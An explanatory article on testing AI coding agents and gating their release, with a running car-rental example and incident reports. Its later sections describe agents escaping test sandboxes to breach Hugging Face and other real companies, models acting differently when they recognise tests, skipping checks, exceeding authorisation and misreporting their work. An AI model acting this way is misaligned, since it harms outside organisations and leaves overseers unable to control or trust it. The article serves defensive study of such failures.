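The tests have full coverage but a mutation score of only 50%. If an agent changed `>=` to `>` by mistake, the firm would overcharge everyone who rents for exactly a week, and the gate would let the change through. Adding tests for six and seven days would detect all four mutants. A perfect score isn't always possible, because some changes don't affect what the code does. For example, `> 6` is equivalent to `>= 7` if rentals last whole days.

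Low coverage is still a useful warning, since a test can't find a fault in a line it never runs. But raising coverage is a poor goal in itself. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the tests that find simulated bugs at the company do not increase coverage.

### Do higher scores mean fewer missed bugs?

Earlier studies of human-written tests found that coverage and mutation scores are poor predictors of how many faults the tests detect once the number of tests is held constant. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the analysis in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, using 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods. Developers had once fixed a real bug in each method, so the researchers could check whether a test failed on the buggy version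 and passed on the fixed one.

When the models worked from the fixed code, those whose tests had higher coverage also tended to have higher mutation scores. The correlation was as high as 0.82 (1 would be perfect) for one kind of coverage. But across samples of tests from the same model, coverage was only weakly related to mutation score or to real bugs found, with correlations typically below 0.2. These weaker correlations are the relevant ones for a company, which usually wants to know whether its own agent's tests are good enough for a particular change.

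Zhao and colleagues also had the models write tests from the buggy code, which is closer to an agent testing its own work. In that setting, coverage no longer reliably indicated how many bugs the tests would find. Mutation scores didn't apply, because mutation testing starts from tests that pass, and a test that exposes an existing bug fails.

### When the code and the tests share a mistake

Suppose the firm asks an agent to give 10% off "for a week or more", and the agent takes this to mean more than seven days. It writes `days > 7`, and then a test that a seven-day rental costs the full $350. The test repeats the code's mistake, so the change passes. Mutation testing could make the test look stronger. If the tool changed `> 7` to the correct `>= 7`, the test would fail, and the tool would count that as a fault detected.

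Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often models miss their own mistakes in this way. They asked five models to solve short Python tasks and kept solutions that ran but gave some wrong answers. They then had the same models write tests, either in the session that had produced the faulty code or in a new session with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

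The models detected about 14% of the faults when they continued in the same session and 25% when they started fresh. Average line coverage was above 95% for every model in both conditions, so coverage did not show this difference or how many faults the tests missed.

The tests that models wrote after seeing the code often ran the faulty case but expected the wrong answer, like the test that expects a $350 charge for a week. When models that had seen the code were asked to reason step by step, or to check their tests afterwards, their fault detection rate was still about 13 percentage points lower than when they simply wrote tests from the description. Giving a model the description as well as the code raised detection by only 1.9 points over the code alone, so the models apparently relied on the code once they had it.

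These detection rates are probably lower than a company would see, because the researchers left out faults that crash the program or that most of the reference tests expose. The models were also mostly small and cheap, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference between the two conditions is more informative than either rate, and all five models did better with a fresh start.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a second checker helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes:

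P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, if the first missed)

Two checks that each miss 20% of faults would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, but 20% if they missed the same faults.

*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) looked for errors by comparing a model's separate attempts at the same task. Disagreement between attempts revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which the models made errors. On the other third, the attempts agreed despite containing errors, so asking the same model again would not have revealed them.

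### CrowdStrike, July 2024

People make shared mistakes too. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its software, a file of patterns used to recognise attacks. The update sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a pattern type whose definition listed 21 inputs, when the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's validator, a program that checks each file before release, was also written for 21 inputs, so it passed the file. When the software tried to read the missing 21st value, Windows crashed.

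Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they all used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st input, so the software never had to read that input. The rental firm's first two tests had the same weakness, since neither covered a rental of exactly seven days.

CrowdStrike had already released four sets of patterns of this type without trouble, and it relied on those releases, the earlier tests and the validator. It didn't run the new patterns in the software itself, which would probably have revealed the crash. It also sent the file out without a staged release. The company now stages its releases and tests every new set of patterns. It has also added a check to stop the software from reading past the inputs it has.

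### Making the tests more independent

A company can separate the tests from the code in several ways, and each leaves a different gap:

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write the tests before the code | Tests that copy the code's mistakes | The agent misreads the request both times |
| Hide the tests from the agent | Code that works only for the tested examples | The tests require details that nobody told the agent |
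| Have another person or model write the tests | One author's misreading | Both authors misread an ambiguous request |
| Protect the test files | Deleted or weakened tests | The tests were weak or out of date already |

Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment supports writing tests before the code, or at least in a session that has never contained it. Neither requires a second model. But even then the tests missed three-quarters of the faults, so a company shouldn't expect this approach to replace the other remedies.

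Tests the agent can read while it works help it find mistakes, but also let it write code that handles only those cases. A company could give the agent some of the tests and keep others for the gate. It could also have a person put a worked example in the request, such as "a seven-day rental at $50 a day costs $315". That takes a minute and would have prevented the misreading of "a week or more".

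Protecting the test files doesn't make the tests better, but the other remedies depend on that protection. Agents sometimes satisfy or skip a check without meeting its purpose. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) counted nine cases in which agents skipped, broke or bypassed a check he had built for their changes to his app. He concluded that a check does not constrain an agent if running it is optional.

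### What maintainers think of passing code

Even independent tests cover only part of what makes a change acceptable. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with the judgement of the software's maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the code and a description of a problem, and a grader runs tests that the agent can't see.

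Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They weren't told which changes were AI-written. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes. METR treated this as the best score an agent could be expected to reach and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

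After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The maintainers rejected some of the passing changes because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Badly written or unconventional code can cause trouble later, when somebody has to change it, but it may work well today. The rejections therefore don't show that half of the passing changes would have harmed users.

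The conditions were also partly unfair to the agents, because they had one attempt, whereas a person would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. But METR told the maintainers not to reject changes for lacking tests, though a real project might. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may well do better. The study is strong evidence that tests alone overstated how many of these agents' changes were ready to merge, but it didn't measure how often passing code fails in production.

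### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark. These were problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them.

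In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests used a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the task. For example, one description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

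These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed. Still, the flawed ones make up at least 16% of all 500 problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

METR found this error far less often. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid change for only one of 27 problems. The two results are compatible because OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected correct solutions that its agents wrote. When a weak agent's solution fails a flawed test, the solution may be wrong anyway. Flawed tests should reject correct solutions from stronger agents more often, since those agents write more of them.

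A flawed test can also pass a solution for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not specify. The model recalled it from the software's published release notes.

Most companies' tests probably have similar flaws, because developers often write tests alongside a particular change. OpenAI explains in later work on coding benchmarks that such tests check that change and were never meant to accept every correct alternative. If the rental firm wants to hide tests from its agent, the tests should check the price a customer pays, and the request should specify any names the tests rely on.

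### Tests written for one change

Becker and colleagues at Meta tried generating new tests for each risky change just before it merges. Most tests pass when someone writes them, and guard against mistakes in later changes. The team instead wanted tests that pass on the old code and fail on the proposed version, because such a failure shows that the change altered the code's behavior.

Their more successful method works as follows:

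1. A language model reads the change, its title and its summary, and infers what the author meant to do.
2. The model lists ways in which an attempt to do this could go wrong.
3. It makes a mutant of the old code for each risk, and writes a test that passes on the old code but fails on the mutant.
4. Software runs the test on the real change. If the test fails, the change may contain a fault like the one in the mutant.

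Suppose an agent is asked to raise the rental firm's weekly discount from 10% to 15%, and accidentally applies it to six-day rentals too. A test that takes its expected prices from the old code would catch the mistake, because six days at $50 used to cost $300 and now cost $255. The agent's misunderstanding of the new task can't affect those expected prices. But a test of the seven-day price would also fail, because the old code charged $315 and the agent was asked to change that discount, so somebody has to work out which failures come from mistakes and which from intended changes.

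Most test failures at Meta were false alarms. Language models and fixed rules filtered the failures, which cut human review by about 70%. Staff examined the rest and contacted an engineer only about promising cases. They described the change in behaviour and asked whether it was expected, so the engineer didn't need to read the test.

Becker and colleagues generated 22,126 tests across all the methods they compared, and 231 of these passed on the old code but failed on a proposed change. The method above did best, finding at least one such failure in 7.9% of the changes it tested. Over about six weeks in autumn 2025, the team contacted engineers about 41 possible faults. The engineers confirmed eight (19.5%), and Meta judged that four would have caused serious failures in production. Of the other four, two led to extra protective code, and the developers who wrote the remaining two changes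 abandoned them.

Four prevented failures is a useful result for so few messages. Engineers needed at most a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. At five minutes each, the 33 unconfirmed alerts would have taken less than three hours, not counting the time Meta's staff spent choosing which alerts to send.

However, the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the confirmation rate is about 10% to 34%. The rate also covers only alerts that people had already selected, on changes that Meta had already scored as risky. The study doesn't report how many faults the tests missed. Because four out of five alerts were unconfirmed, the tests work much better for flagging a change to the engineer than for blocking the merge.

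### Tests that fail by chance

Some of Meta's false alarms had nothing to do with the code. A test can fail because a server is down, the software that runs the tests has crashed, or two operations finished in a different order. Engineers call a test "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code.

Even if each test rarely fails by chance, a gate with many tests can often block correct changes. If a gate requires 1,000 tests to pass, and each has an independent 0.05% chance of failing on a correct change, it blocks 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%, of correct changes. Keeping this below 1% would require each test to fail by chance only about once in 100,000 runs.

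Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes contain a fault that the tests always detect. The gate halts those 20, but it also halts about 386 of the 980 sound changes, so only about one halt in 20 is justified. Staff who see this every day will start to override the gate routinely, and some of the 20 faulty changes will go through. Lowering the false-block rate can therefore prevent more harm than adding tests.

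A common remedy is to run each failed test again and halt the change only if it fails twice. In the example, this would cut the share of sound changes halted from 39% to about 0.03%. Rerunning doesn't help if a server stays down for both runs, and it hides real faults that appear only some of the time. Suppose a change lets two customers book the same car if they click at the same moment, and a test reveals this in half of its runs. Requiring two failures lowers the chance of halting the change from 50% to 25%.

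The firm can find its flaky tests by running the whole test suite repeatedly on unchanged code. Any test that both passes and fails is unreliable, and the firm can take it out of the gate until someone repairs it. The gate won't check whatever that test covered in the meantime, so the firm should give each removed test an owner and a deadline.

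## Can testing keep an unsafe agent from being released?

An agent whose code passes every test may still do harm when it works directly on live systems. A company therefore also needs a gate for the agent, which each new version must pass before it gets access to those systems. Any change to the model, prompt or tools makes a new version. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in one security test could become over 100 times less likely to break into computer infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's production prompt and surrounding software. The gate should therefore test the exact combination of model, prompt and tools that the company plans to release.

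### A release gate, step by step

If the car-rental firm wants to move its booking agent to a newer model, its gate could work like this:

1. The firm writes scenarios. Most resemble ordinary bookings, some call for a refusal, and some are impossible within the agent's permissions, so the agent should stop and tell someone.
2. Before seeing any results, the firm decides what counts as a failure and how many failures it will accept. It might accept two badly worded emails in 1,000 runs but no deleted bookings.
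3. The agent attempts every scenario many times, in a copy of the firm's systems with invented customers.
4. Software checks the final database and the log of tool calls, and compares them with the agent's own account of its work.
5. The current version of the agent attempts the same scenarios under the same conditions.
6. A named person reviews the results and can halt the release without anyone else's agreement. Missing results count as a failure, so the gate fails closed.

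The impossible scenarios matter because agents may look for a way around their limits when they can't finish a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. When agents broke out of that test in July 2026 and shared notes on how to proceed, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

Even with a threshold fixed in advance, an agent is more likely to pass by chance if the firm keeps retaking the test. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the firm makes ten prompt changes that have no real effect and repeats the test after each, the chance of at least one clean result is about 40%. The firm should record every attempt and use new scenarios after a failure.

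Comparing versions has a similar weakness. If the firm accepts any version that fails up to 10% more often than the last, ten releases could raise the failure rate 2.6-fold, so the firm also needs a fixed limit on the failure rate. Small differences also take many runs to detect. At the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%.

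### What clean runs prove

An agent that deletes the wrong booking in one run out of 20 will pass a single test 95% of the time. The airline experiments showed how inconsistently agents can perform on the same task, and how safely they act can also vary from run to run.

During a security test, one of Anthropic's research models reached a real company's systems by mistake, identified the target as real, and stopped. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated this as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. Anthropic then restarted the model from several points in the record of that run, and in most of the new runs it continued the attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the model may have stopped by luck.

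If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 similar tasks at that rate |
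|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

The bound is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the results, and the true rate may be much lower. A single failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 runs.

The runs also have to be independent, and repeats of the same scenario may not be. If the rental firm runs 30 scenarios ten times each, the bound could be close to 10% instead of 1%.

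A clean result also means only that nobody noticed a failure. If the firm's checks detect 80% of failures, the bound after 300 clean runs rises from 1% to 1.25%. Checks can detect a far smaller share. Anthropic did not find a January 2026 breach until August, and its first search for such cases had missed it. Before Anthropic disclosed that breach, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had objected that another breach had gone undetected for about three months, and saw no sign that the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

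For the worst failures, no realistic number of tests is enough. Suppose the rental agent handles 10,000 tasks a year and the firm would tolerate losing its database once a decade, or once in 100,000 tasks. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent meets that limit would take 300,000 test runs without a loss. It is much easier to give the agent a login that can't delete the database.

### When real tasks differ from test tasks

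The 3/n bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. Customers may ask for things the firm didn't think to test, and a dangerous combination of circumstances can be very rare in ordinary tests.

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 security test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six runs in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 runs from the full set would have had about a 1.3% chance of including at least one of the six. But when Anthropic simulated the circumstances of the most serious case, the same model, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

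The two rates suggest that a few runs of the right scenario can reveal more than thousands of ordinary ones. They aren't directly comparable, though, because many of the 141,006 runs probably had no working internet connection, and several models took part. It is also hard to think of the right scenario beforehand. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution. The company has since added one, and says that other gaps probably remain.

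The rental firm can narrow the gap by building scenarios from real requests, with the customers' details removed. It can also give the new version a copy of each day's requests and record the changes the agent proposes without carrying them out. This tests the agent on real tasks at no risk to customers, but only up to its first change to a booking, because its next step would depend on the result of a change that was never made.

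### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to the company's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi infers that later versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. That is a guess, but the increase does make good test results less reassuring.

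For example, suppose an agent recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. After 300 clean runs, only the 30 it did not recognise are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its real failure rate is then about 10% instead of 1%.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it treats its actions as having no real consequences. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, always after describing their surroundings as simulated. That description was correct, so the 30% figure may overstate the danger. But Mythos 5 described its surroundings the same way while it was attacking real systems, so a company can't safely dismiss such results just because the model identified the test.

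A model's statements are also unreliable evidence of what it has recognised. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that claim in September, after changing the evidence in the record of the Mythos 5 run and restarting the model. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on the model's actions, and the model stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

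The rental firm could run a simpler version of this experiment by testing each scenario twice, once with obvious clues such as "Test Customer 1" and once with realistic names and booking histories. If the agent fails more often in the realistic version, its scores on the other version overstate how safe it is. Equal scores would be less informative, since the agent might have recognised both versions as tests.

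### A release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not meet its safety standards in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests it also did not accurately report what it had done, and OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor.

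Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when doing so could be unsafe. The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early. A gate that measured only completed tasks would probably have favoured the new model. OpenAI could see the problem because it also tested whether the model stayed within its authority.

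This is good evidence that OpenAI's gate can stop a commercially important release, but it is harder to judge whether the gate works well. In press accounts of its decision, OpenAI has not disclosed the threshold, the number of runs or the model's scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had fixed the threshold in advance. They also can't measure how much harm the gate prevented, because customers never used the model.

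OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the safety report that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The new fault may be much milder, but without the scores we can't tell whether the model improved enough or OpenAI accepted more risk.

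### Tests that caused harm

A release gate can't control what an agent does before release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so it might never have gone through a release gate.

#### The Hugging Face breach

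OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, so it had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' agents have. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, then searched other companies' systems for answers to their test.

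According to OpenAI's technical report (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines between 10 and 13 July, obtained login credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's two accounts describe these:

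| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not yet understand the significance of the messages |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it did not need to stop |
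| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and investigators found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline and made repairs, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

On 27 June, OpenAI's alarm worked, and people correctly traced it to the test. Testing continued because nobody had to show that it was safe to continue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7–13 July, so the May and June decisions were outside the scope of their independent report.

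OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company had used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so they should do well on this case. An earlier alert also would not have helped if staff had again let the test continue.

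#### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

The Hugging Face disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. The tests ran in environments supplied by an outside partner, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments had internet access, although the models were told in their prompt that there was none.

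In the first case, four runs attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the third, the research model broke into another company's application before it stopped. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

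The connection was already open, so these models didn't have to defeat a barrier as OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the breaches or made them less likely. It had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment.

### Test environments that fail closed

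A test environment needs to fail closed even more than an ordinary guard does. Dangerous actions are more likely in security tests, because the agent is asked to carry out attacks, often with safeguards off. Halting a test also does little harm, because no customer is waiting for the result. If one run in 100 attempts something dangerous outside the test, and halting a harmless run costs $50, then by the formula for broken guards, halting is better whenever a dangerous attempt would do more than $4,950 of harm.

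For the rental firm, this means no connection to outside networks and no live credentials unless someone has expressly granted them. A token like the one at PocketOS should never be among the test files. The firm also has to confirm the isolation, with a small program called a probe that tries to connect to the outside from within the environment:

```
before each run, and every minute during it:
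    if the probe has not reported:            halt
    if it reached an address not on the list: halt
    if it found a live credential:            halt
    if the monitor is not responding:         halt
```

The probe should also connect to one permitted address, such as the model's own service. Otherwise a broken probe that can't connect to anything would look like proof of isolation.

A probe can check only the routes someone told it to try, so it would probably have missed the one OpenAI's agents found through the package service. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model itself look for a way out of the test environment beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access, preferably inside a second sealed environment. It also asks them to verify the configuration before every evaluation and keep the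 keys to the model's service outside the environment. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects escape attempts or unexpected internet access, blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had resumed external security tests after a pause of several weeks.

OpenAI's changes mainly restrict indirect routes to the internet. The only service through which high-risk tests may still reach it is a controlled one that supplies stored copies of web content. Two separate layers of network controls enforce the limits, one around each test environment and one around the wider group of machines, so a single mistake should not open a route out. The rental firm could avoid the package service's weakness more simply by copying the software its tests need into the environment before the tests start.

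Some tests need internet access, and requiring permission to connect is not enough protection for them. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access for a test in July 2026. After failing at its assigned task, the model tried unsuccessfully to get harmful code accepted into a real software project, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from one point in that run, it began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Permission should therefore specify which addresses the agent may reach and what it may do there, and the test should halt if the agent exceeds those limits.

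Halting also has to be quick. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its network limits and contacted a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If that alert was among the most severe, the response took about five times as long as the rules allow. OpenAI then paused training and other tool use for its most capable models, and resumed training only after cutting off their internet access. In August, it had said it was working on software to end a test automatically if staff did not respond to an alert.
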